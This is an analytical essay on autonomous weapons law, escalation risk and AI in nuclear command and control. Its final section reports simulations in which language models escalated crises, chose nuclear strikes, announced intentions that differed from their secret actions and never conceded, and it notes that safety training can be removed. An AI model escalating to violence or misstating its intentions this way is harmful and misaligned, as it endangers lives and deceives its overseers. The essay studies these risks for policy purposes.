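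The second claim is harder to refute, but it still depends partly on the technology. If tests showed that a weapon recognised surrender very reliably, a commander would have better grounds for predicting that its strikes would be lawful. The ICRC's objection to anti-personnel weapons rests partly on the judgement that a target profile is "unlikely" to capture all the signs that a person is protected. Its argument is strongest where no sensor can detect the facts that matter, such as a thief's motive or next week's battle plan.

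The case against unpredictable weapons is simpler, because the law already forbids weapons that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC says that using a weapon amounts to "blind firing" if nobody can understand or predict what sets it off. It is mainly concerned with machine-learning systems whose behaviour changes after activation, and with swarms that behave in ways none of their members would alone. The case is less clear for a recognition system that stops learning before an army fields it, because users might predict its error rate well without being able to explain any single error. The ICRC sets no figure for how much predictability is enough.

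### What the Martens clause adds

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the Martens clause applies where existing agreements don't cover a situation. Named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague peace conference of 1899, the clause recurs in the Geneva Conventions. Under it, civilians and combatants still have the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A government therefore can't simply infer that it may do whatever no treaty forbids.

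The clause lets critics use the moral objection in legal argument. Human Rights Watch reads the principles of humanity as requiring respect for human dignity as well as life, so a weapon could be legally objectionable because of how it kills. According to L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, an ICRC meeting on ethics considered whether humanity and public conscience could allow machines to hold power over life and death. Humanitarian agencies there stressed the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

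Lawyers disagree about the Martens Clause's legal force. Some think it can make a weapon unlawful by itself. Others treat it as a guide to interpreting other rules, or as a reminder that customary law still applies. "Public conscience" is also hard to establish, since opinion polls, government votes and religious leaders' statements don't always agree. The ICRC's latest legal paper sets the clause aside and bases its case on distinction, proportionality and precautions, so its case doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. The clause probably offers stronger support for writing a new rule than for claiming that one already exists.

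### The accountability gap

Sparrow's argument concerns who is responsible for unlawful killings by autonomous weapons. A commander who deliberately uses one to massacre civilians is clearly guilty. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon kills people it should not have and nobody intended or foresaw it. *A Hazard to Human Rights* considers who might be to blame in that case.

Commanders aren't normally guilty of crimes that their subordinates choose to commit. The exception is command responsibility, which applies when commanders knew or should have known about a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch treats the weapon as the subordinate and finds that the doctrine doesn't fit, because the commander could not have foreseen what the weapon would do, so could not have prevented it, and a weapon can't be punished afterwards.

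Programmers don't decide where an army will use their software or against whom, and they can't anticipate every situation that will arise. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Victims might sue the manufacturer, but American law largely protects defence contractors. A contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A separate exception protects contractors from liability for harm to people the military targets. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that these rules are specific to the United States. It adds that few victims anywhere have the money or technical information to sue, and that commanders might use the weapons more freely if they expected the manufacturer to take the blame.

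Punishment takes away something the offender values. An autonomous weapon values nothing, so punishing it would not deter other weapons or satisfy the victim's family.

Human Rights Watch concludes that victims would lose their right to a remedy, which under human-rights law includes both compensation and the prosecution of serious violations. Heyns went further, writing that the use of a robot should count as unethical and unlawful if nobody can be responsible for what it does.

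The usual reply is that existing law already covers these cases, partly because a weapon isn't like a subordinate. If, as the ICRC holds, a person carries out the attack by activating the weapon, command responsibility is the wrong doctrine for judging the commander who activates it. That commander is directly responsible, as someone who fires a missile is. Saying that the weapon's behaviour was unforeseeable is a weak defence, because activating a weapon whose effects one can't foresee is itself an indiscriminate attack. Command responsibility would still apply to a general who knew that officers were using such weapons recklessly and let them carry on.

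State responsibility narrows the accountability gap further. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for their violations, generally without proof that a particular soldier had a guilty mind.

These replies narrow the gap considerably and show that "nobody would be responsible" is too strong, but they don't close it. A state can pay compensation but can't be imprisoned, and families often have no court where they can make a foreign army pay. A criminal conviction also requires more than a breach of the rules. The grave breaches that Human Rights Watch cites involve intentionally targeting civilians or knowingly launching an attack that would harm them disproportionately. An officer who followed the manual for an approved weapon, and had no reason to expect it to hit an ambulance, would probably be guilty of neither.

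A court can try a soldier for murder if he shoots a man he can see surrendering, but if an autonomous weapon shoots the same man, there may be only a malfunction to investigate. Defenders of these weapons can answer that the law also treats it as an accident when an ordinary missile's guidance fails, and nobody proposes banning missiles because of it. But an autonomous weapon, unlike an ordinary missile, replaces a soldier's judgement about who is a target. As armies hand more of these judgements to weapons, the law would treat a larger share of wrongful deaths as accidents. This is a reason to worry, but it doesn't by itself show that every such weapon should be illegal. States could reduce the problem by requiring predictable weapons, detailed records and a named officer who answers for each activation.

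### Bias and policing

Target profiles may be less accurate for some people than for others. *A Hazard to Human Rights* cites a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women they exceeded 20% in one program and 34% in the other two. A weapon trained on military records in which nearly all the fighters are men may also too often classify young male civilians as combatants.

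Disability is a surprisingly prominent concern. A weapon could mistake a cane for a gun, or give a spoken warning that a deaf person can't hear. In one experiment described by Human Rights Watch, a model would have used force against somebody travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. More training data made it more confident in this error. Where extra data would help, collecting it could mean more surveillance of groups already at risk, which Human Rights Watch regards as a violation of privacy.

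Most of this evidence comes from civilian software, so it shows that such errors are possible but not how often a weapon would make them. The gender figures are also several years old. Human soldiers and police officers are biased too, but Human Rights Watch argues that people can learn to check their prejudices and be held accountable for them, whereas a weapon may keep repeating an error with no operator to notice it. Better engineering could still weaken the argument from bias more than any other part of the case. The argument also applies to decision-support systems, which use similar methods.

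The objection to police use is more fundamental. In war, soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants because of their status, even if they pose no threat at that moment. Police may use force only when it is necessary and in proportion to the threat, and firearms only as a last resort, essentially to protect life. They may not shoot any category of people on sight, so no target profile for people could be lawful. Officers must also try to calm people down where possible, but someone facing an armed machine might not know what they are supposed to do, and might look more threatening because they are frightened.

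Protests are even harder to judge, because demonstrators may wear gas masks, carry mock weapons and push one another without the assembly becoming violent. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. Heyns had warned that states could use such weapons to suppress domestic enemies and terrorise the population. Asaro adds that a government might not need to fire them, since the threat could be enough to keep people at home. These are mainly predictions about what governments would do, but they explain why Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that applies in peacetime, whereas the CCW talks have concentrated on armed conflict.

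### The two-part rule

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) proposed new binding rules, which it has since restated in more detail. They would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Each argument supports some parts of the proposal better than others:

| Proposed rule | Main support |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | The law against indiscriminate weapons; accountability |
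| Ban weapons that target people | Dignity; the difficulty of recognising surrender and injury; bias |
| Allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Distinction, because the status of other objects changes |
| Limit the duration, area and number of strikes, and use the weapons only where civilians are absent | Proportionality and precautions |
| Supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off, as far as feasible | The duty to cancel an unlawful attack; accountability |

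The ICRC would require the weapon to destroy or disable itself where supervision isn't feasible. Human Rights Watch proposes a similar structure but adds a general duty to keep meaningful human control over any use of force. It would ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and its proposal would also cover the police.

The ICRC models its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons partly on the landmine ban. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them decided restrictions weren't enough and banned anti-personnel mines, though anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC admits anti-personnel mines haven't disappeared, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their adversaries do. It considers the 1995 ban on blinding lasers more successful, since states agreed to it before any army had used the lasers in battle.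 It hopes to repeat this success by having anti-personnel autonomous weapons banned before anyone develops them. That may no longer be possible, given the capabilities the Kargu-2's manufacturer once advertised.

The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects also fits some of the arguments imperfectly. An autonomous weapon that recognises a tank by its shape will kill the crew without anyone considering them as individuals, possibly while they are trying to surrender. The ICRC would allow the attack, within its other limits, because a tank is a stable and recognisable military objective. That rule makes sense as a way to reduce unlawful strikes, but anyone who objects to machines killing people at all has reason to think it too weak. Conversely, if weapons became very good at recognising surrender and injury, the legal grounds for a complete ban on targeting people would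 weaken, and its supporters would have to rely more on the argument from dignity.

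## The security case: easier wars, fast escalation and wide spread of weapons

Many security scholars would worry even about an autonomous weapon that never struck a civilian and always recognised a surrender. Most of the legal objections would not apply to such a weapon, but it could still attack a lawful target when nobody wanted a war.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security described how this might happen in the center's 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He argued that launching a Harpy loitering munition is a decision to use force, because its operators cannot recover it. But a commander can send a reusable drone to patrol a tense area before any fighting has begun. If that drone is armed and selects its own targets, the commander may also have handed it the decision to start hostilities.

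In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued more broadly that autonomous weapons would make force easier to use, react to one another faster than people could intervene, set off an arms race and spread widely. Their argument doesn't depend on the weapons breaking any law. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, are not neutral, since both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which has long called for limits on these weapons.

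### The political cost of war

Soldiers' deaths abroad usually hurt a government politically, and sending machines instead reduces that harm. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make the favourable assumption that these weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. They still expect wars to become more frequent, possibly enough to outweigh the lives saved in each one.

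If a country used autonomous weapons to attack a much weaker one, its public would have few deaths of its own soldiers to protest. The weaker side could no longer deter an invasion by threatening to kill the invaders, and might turn to terrorism or assassination instead. Between equally strong countries, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more small clashes, any of which could escalate. Better engineering makes this problem worse because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

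Most of the evidence comes from remotely piloted drones. Heyns, the UN expert, said drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory. Altmann and Sauer also cite wargames to support the claim that leaders use uncrewed systems where they would have hesitated to risk a crew.

A drone pilot thousands of miles away is already safe. Removing the crew accounts for much of the reduction in the political risk of going to war, and software that chooses targets adds less. That software does let armies replace people in more roles, use far more machines than they have pilots, and keep attacking when the enemy jams the radio link. Still, a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remote control would leave much of this problem in place.

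Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose going further than such a treaty in this respect. They want states to use autonomous weapons only where they also have a meaningful human presence on the battlefield, partly so that aggression still puts the aggressor's own soldiers at risk. Governments would probably struggle to justify that risk to soldiers' families. Casualties also restrain some governments more than others. Altmann and Sauer think the effect matters most in democracies, and Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses.

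### Machines reacting to machines

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, focuses on how autonomous weapons can speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices, according to the summary of his talk *When Speed Kills*. Armed forces want the speed because the side that reacts first has an advantage. A radio link can add seconds to a weapon's response, and waiting for a human decision can add minutes. Once both sides remove these delays, each side's software reacts directly to the other's. Neither side can test this interaction beforehand, because neither will share its software with its enemy.

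Altmann and Sauer point to a harmless example from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27% above. Each rule makes some commercial sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by roughly a quarter every time they ran, until a person noticed.

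In the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. Computerised high-frequency trading played an essential part, and circuit breakers (rules that automatically suspend trading) stopped the slide. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such breakers and that a "flash war" would be far worse.

Altmann and Sauer identify the main weakness in the comparison with financial markets. An exchange can make everyone who trades on it pause at once, but states have no higher authority that could do the same. Exchanges can also cancel absurd trades afterwards, while military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

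These differences make war look more dangerous than trading, but others make it look less so. Trading programs trade constantly, while armed patrols meet less often, their missiles take time to arrive, and they run out of ammunition. A runaway exchange of fire might therefore end before it spread. The flash crash is good evidence that sensible rules can combine badly, but we can't infer from it how often the rules governing weapons would do so.

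### An encounter between two patrols

In an invented example of the danger, two rival states, North and South, keep armed autonomous boats in a disputed strait. North's boats shadow foreign naval craft at three kilometres and launch decoys if a targeting radar tracks them. South's boats switch on their targeting radar when a foreign craft comes within two kilometres, and fire on any craft that launches something towards them. Boats on both sides return fire when attacked and alert the others nearby, which join in.

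| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Some minutes before | South's boat turns to avoid a fishing vessel, and the gap to North's boat begins to close |
| 0 seconds | The gap falls below two kilometres, and South's boat switches on its targeting radar |
| 2 seconds | North's boat detects the radar and launches decoys |
| 4 seconds | South's software classifies the decoys as missiles, and the boat fires |
| 6 seconds | North's boat returns fire and alerts its group |
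| 10 seconds | The rest of North's group fires on South's nearest vessels, including a patrol ship with a crew |
| Under a minute | A missile hits the patrol ship and kills sailors |

Every rule here is defensible, and neither government ordered an attack. While the gap was closing, a supervisor on either side could have slowed a boat or radioed the other side, but only if someone was watching and thought the closing gap worth acting on. Only four seconds passed between the radar and the first missile, too little time for anyone to understand what was happening.

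Human approval would have helped most before South's first shot. If South's boat had needed an officer's approval to fire, the decoys would have fallen into the sea and the officer would have seen that there was no missile. If there had been a missile, South would have lost an uncrewed boat. Supporters of autonomy have themselves argued that machines can delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. Requiring approval before other boats joined in would also have helped, by confining the fight to two uncrewed boats.

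Waiting is riskier when a whole force is at stake. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, each able to destroy the other if it strikes first. A few seconds' delay might lose the battle, so commanders would be tempted to let the software respond at once. It might then respond to a glint of sunlight that it mistook for a rocket's flame. The two states in the example also had an unlucky combination of rules. Real navies would try to avoid such a combination, but they would have to guess the other side's rules.

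### The same mistake everywhere

Scharre also warns that if a weapon's targeting software fails, the damage depends on how far the weapon can travel, how long it can search and how much ammunition it carries. He compares weapons that attack radars. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular radar can search only a small area for a short time. A faulty Harpy can search a much wider area but hit only one wrong target. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

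Fleets add to the danger because their members run the same software. If an army has 1,000 weapons, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking a friendly vehicle on any given day, and the errors are independent, it should expect about one such attack a day. If instead the weapons share a flaw that some rare condition triggers on one day in a thousand, the average is still one a day, but all 1,000 attacks happen on the same day. Soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at once. A low error rate in testing is therefore only partly reassuring.

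Scharre doubts that better design can remove this risk entirely. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" is that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the critical failures happened within 13 seconds. Operators took eight minutes to find that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another was stuck open. People supervising a swarm might be just as confused, with far less time to work out what has gone wrong.

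Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to think such fears are exaggerated. He is writing mainly about nuclear forces, but several of his points apply more widely. Militaries don't want weapons with large safety flaws, because such weapons don't work. Leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. AI is also hard to validate, which is already a major obstacle to its adoption by American forces. These are good reasons to expect caution in peacetime, but they are weaker for a side that is losing a war.

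### RAND's wargame

RAND explored some of these questions in a wargame and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Wong, its lead author, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as fast.

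In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, roughly as a government might put its forces on alert. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

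This evidence is only suggestive. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. The takeaways come from a single wargame, with no comparison game that put crewed forces in the same crisis, so they can't show how much of the escalation was due to autonomy. The game used no real weapons, so the result also depends on how the designers assumed autonomous weapons would behave. Later games haven't settled the matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI systems as the players, and they conclude that we don't know where the escalation comes from.

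### When only a machine is lost

A serious counterargument is that a government can more easily let an attack go if a rival has destroyed only a machine and nobody has died. Before its game, the RAND team speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. The game ended differently, but Wong's account gives the idea some support. "The first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature," she said, which implies that the earlier losses had mattered less.

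Two real incidents are consistent with this. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it within days. According to CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, China called the drone a hazard to navigation and the United States called the seizure unlawful. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

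These cases support the reply, but each also gives a reason to doubt it. China might well not have seized a boat with American sailors aboard, and CNA lists the incident as an example of how unclear the thresholds are for uncrewed craft. Removing the crew may make incidents more common but each one less dangerous. If incidents became three times as common and each was half as likely to escalate, escalation would still be 50% more frequent. Nobody has reliable values for either number. Trump had hours to change his mind, and he held back after weighing the loss of a machine against human lives. South's boat in the invented strait had no person to make that judgment.

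The war in Ukraine is a poor test of these arguments, even though both sides use drones on a huge scale. Russia launched its full invasion before the recent advances in autonomy, so the war can't show whether autonomy makes wars easier to start. Autonomy's effect on later escalation would be hard to separate from the effects of Western arms deliveries, nuclear threats and the state of the front. A crisis between two countries that were still at peace and both had autonomous patrols would be more informative. In spring 2026, Horowitz thought military AI was at too early a stage to support even a weak empirical claim about nuclear stability.

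### Racing to field them

Arms races worry security scholars partly because rivals who fear falling behind may field weapons before they understand them. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. He added, in a remark quoted by Altmann and Sauer, that America might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

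How hard such a race is to stop depends on what each side wants. Two countries that would each give up the weapons if the other did mainly need reassurance. Reassurance is not enough if one country wants to be the only one with them, because it has a reason to build them whatever its rival does. Work's remarks suggest that the United States was closer to wanting reassurance, at least in public and at that time.

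Since then the major powers have planned large uncrewed forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia aim to begin major automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030, and that the Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, saying that he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" to gain a month for other preparations. Remotely controlled weapons could carry out such a plan, but if an enemy jammed their radio links, commanders would be strongly tempted to use weapons that choose their own targets.

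In Horowitz's account of how people learn to use technology, users often overrate a new technology and stop looking for its errors, then later may trust it too little. An arms race encourages armies to deploy weapons during the period of overconfidence. Speed adds further pressure in a crisis. In a talk summarised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz noted that machines can hasten a country's defeat as well as its victory, and that a nuclear power that feared a sudden defeat might automate its own first strike.

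### Cheap parts and copied software

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium or plutonium, special equipment and a large state programme, all of which other governments can watch for. Governments have far fewer chances to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Altmann and Sauer point out that the sensors come from civilian markets, where the price of some laser scanners for self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars, and that anyone can copy software or steal it over a network. They count ten countries developing armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001, and think any of them could add some autonomy.

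Export controls on the most powerful AI chips would do little to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its computer performs about 100 trillion operations per second, while the American export limit in force when they wrote was 4,800 trillion. A drone needs a small, low-power chip, much like the one in a warehouse robot.

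Armed groups could also benefit from autonomous weapons. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State have all used armed drones. Such groups can already fly drones by remote control, so autonomy would mainly let them fly more drones at once and make the drones harder to jam. An army that wants to obey the law needs software that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but a group that doesn't care whom it hits can use much cruder software.

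Autonomous weapons could spread widely without being equally good everywhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the main limit on how well these weapons work will be military training data, such as images of enemy vehicles in realistic conditions, which civilian companies don't have. They would protect those data and the finished targeting models but leave general AI research open. This might keep the best weapons scarce for a time, though Altmann and Sauer doubt that any technical lead would last.

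### Verifying a software setting

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted weapons such as missiles, tanks and warheads. They can't count autonomous weapons this way, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's approval. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference may be little more than a checkbox on a screen. A drone such as the Kargu-2 looks the same from the outside in either mode.

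Inspecting the software would hardly help, because no state would be willing to show its weapons' code to a rival who could search it for weaknesses. Even if one did, it could change the weapons' settings back minutes after the inspectors left. This difficulty of verification feeds the arms race, because a government that can't tell whether its rival has kept a promise may assume the worst. It also limits the signalling that players in RAND's wargame attempted, since an enemy can't easily see how much autonomy a weapon has.

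Altmann and Sauer suggest checking after the event instead. Each weapon would carry a "glass box", a secure recorder of the data passed between the weapon and its operators. If another party to the treaty suspected a violation, the owner would have to hand the encrypted records to an international body. Investigators could then see whether a person had approved the attack.

The proposal is sensible but has gaps. An attack drone that dives into its target destroys its recorder. The operator's station could keep a copy, but only while the communication link works, and armies want autonomy most when the link fails. A missing record might therefore mean a violation, jamming or an ordinary crash. Even a complete record would not show whether the human control was meaningful. A state could also honestly pass every peacetime investigation while keeping the autonomous mode ready for a major war.

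Altmann and Sauer nevertheless favour a binding ban on deployment and use, arguing that states would have more reason to solve the verification problem if they had a ban to enforce. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) still held that the strategic and ethical risks outweighed the military benefits. Horowitz proposes a more modest "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. It would give militaries a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy. CNAS (2024) similarly recommended that the United States and China amend their existing air and maritime safety arrangements to cover uncrewed craft.

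Such rules would not stop either country from building autonomous weapons, nor would they protect anyone those weapons target in a war. But they are much easier to check than software, because anyone with a radar can see whether a drone keeps its distance. Breaking Defense reported that experts who played a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution thought such rules worth adopting even if China refused or cheated. In the invented strait, a rule that kept the boats three kilometres apart, whichever boat turned, would have prevented the whole sequence.

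## AI in military and nuclear command: what could go wrong

Commanders use software to learn where armed boats are and what they seem to be doing. Rules that keep the boats apart do not cover this software, and neither do most proposals on autonomous weapons. But it can help start a war if it gives a false picture to someone with the authority to use force. The danger is greatest in nuclear command and control, where a leader might have only a few minutes to decide and a mistake could kill millions of people.

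According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Newer AI worries people because it could take over more of the work of interpretation.

### From the sensor to the order

American nuclear command and control is a patchwork of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to estimates cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* sorts the work into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Following one piece of information from a sensor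 to an order makes it easier to see where errors could enter.

| Step | What AI could do | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick out faint signals in satellite, radar or sonar data | Sunlight, a space rocket or fake data from a hacker registers as a missile |
| Warning | Combine data from several sensors and raise an alarm | A false alarm, or a real launch that triggers none |
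| Assessment | Estimate who launched what, at which targets and why | An exercise appears in the briefing as an attack |
| Options | Draft responses and predict the results of each | The list leaves out waiting, or understates the enemy's likely retaliation |
| Decision | Recommend one of the options | A leader adopts a confident recommendation that nobody has had time to check |
| Order | Route and authenticate messages, or launch automatically if the leaders are dead | A forged order gets through, a genuine recall does not, or missiles launch without any decision |

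An error early in a chain of programs can look like a fact by the end. Suppose one program gives a 60% probability that a patch of heat is a missile. The next lists it as a probable launch, and a third drafts a briefing that refers to a detected launch. The leader reading the briefing can't see the 60%. Human staff also drop caveats as reports move up, but someone at each level can call the level below and ask. If software handles several steps in a few seconds, nobody may get the chance to ask until the briefing is finished.

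Armed forces have a similar chain for conventional war, and its failures could spread into the nuclear one. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* points out that military AI can influence nuclear escalation even when no nuclear system contains AI. Opaque advice from a decision-support system can bias a commander towards acting, and a faster pace leaves less time to notice a misjudgement. For example, a targeting program might recommend bombing a radar because it guides anti-aircraft missiles. An officer could approve the strike without knowing that the radar also warns the enemy of nuclear attack, and the enemy could mistake the bombing for an attempt to disable its warning system before a nuclear strike.

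### Launching a weapon and shaping a belief

A machine can contribute to an unintended launch by misleading a president into believing that an attack has begun. Popular fears centre on a computer that launches missiles by itself, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, but an article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing this does little to reduce the real risks of unintended launches.

Most policy on AI in nuclear command covers only the decision to launch. Most nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describes a policy that keeps AI out of launch decisions, even as AI spreads through the earlier stages of sensing, warning and decision support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* likewise predicts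 that AI's role in American nuclear forces will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

A president could see 200 incoming missiles on a screen, read that one response would save the most lives, and order it six minutes later. Even if the missiles did not exist, the state would have kept its promise that a human would decide.

A government can promise that no computer will launch its missiles, but it can't sensibly promise that no computer will influence the person who does, because every warning system, even an ordinary radar, shapes what leaders believe. To limit AI's influence, it would have to make a more detailed commitment, such as keeping one source of warning free of AI or showing leaders how uncertain each estimate is. Governments are a long way from making such commitments. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear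 Nexus* finds that they generally agree on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions but not on how to define it or put it into practice.

### A false alarm and its arithmetic

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported a malfunction because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The Soviet authorities later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered as rocket exhaust.

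Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but he had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Relations between the superpowers were very bad that month, though, and a false report would have reached people who half expected an attack.

Petrov's case doesn't show whether AI would help. Better software might have learned to recognise sunlight on clouds and raised no alarm. But Petrov's best argument was about the purpose of a first strike, which wasn't in the satellite data. He also doubted the system partly because it was new, and an officer whose software had been right for ten years might not have doubted it.

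A hypothetical example shows why doubt is usually the right response to an alarm. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of quiet checks, and that one check in 100,000 coincides with a real attack. In 100,000 checks, the system should raise, on average, about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Most alarms are false despite the low error rate because real attacks are so rare.

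Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1% |
| The system makes a hundredth as many false alarms | 50% |
| One check in 1,000 coincides with an attack, as it might in a severe crisis | 50% |
| An alarm counts only if a second, equally good system with independent errors agrees | 91% |
| As above, but the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2% |

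A second independent source of warning data helps far more than a hundredfold improvement in the first, which is why warning centres compare satellite data with radar. AI could undo that benefit if the same model processed both streams, or if engineers trained two models on the same simulated attacks. Both sources might then make the same mistake, which would still appear on screen as two confirmations.

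An alarm does deserve more belief when war is close, as in the crisis line of the table, but a leader can misjudge how likely an attack is. If the chance is one in 100,000 and the leader thinks it is one in 1,000, they will treat an alarm as 50% likely to be real when the true figure is 1%. Anything that makes a leader overestimate the enemy's hostility, including a bad AI assessment further along the chain, makes a false alarm more dangerous.

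All of these figures are heavily simplified. Nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can measure how often attacks occur or what share of them a system would detect.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have run the most experiments on the options and decision steps, mainly because language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft advice about almost anything. In these experiments, researchers give a model an imaginary crisis and record what it chooses.

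*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three starting situations (a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the quiet world, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26.

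Nuclear strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 ordered none. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions. It wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to justify one of them.

All of these models are now obsolete. The gap between GPT-4 and its raw version may still matter, because users can strip safety training from a model fairly easily, as Rivera and colleagues note. An army would have a reason to remove that training if it made a model refuse too many questions about killing.

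The most alarming results come from a later experiment. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could be different, from a ladder that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns:

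- At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95% of games.
- No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.
- After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.
- Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the game's rule for random accidents turned a lesser choice into a bigger one.

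These figures depend a good deal on the game's rules. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Earlier turns gave a model evidence that escalation gained territory. No humans played the game, so it is unknown whether experts would have shown more restraint under the same rules.

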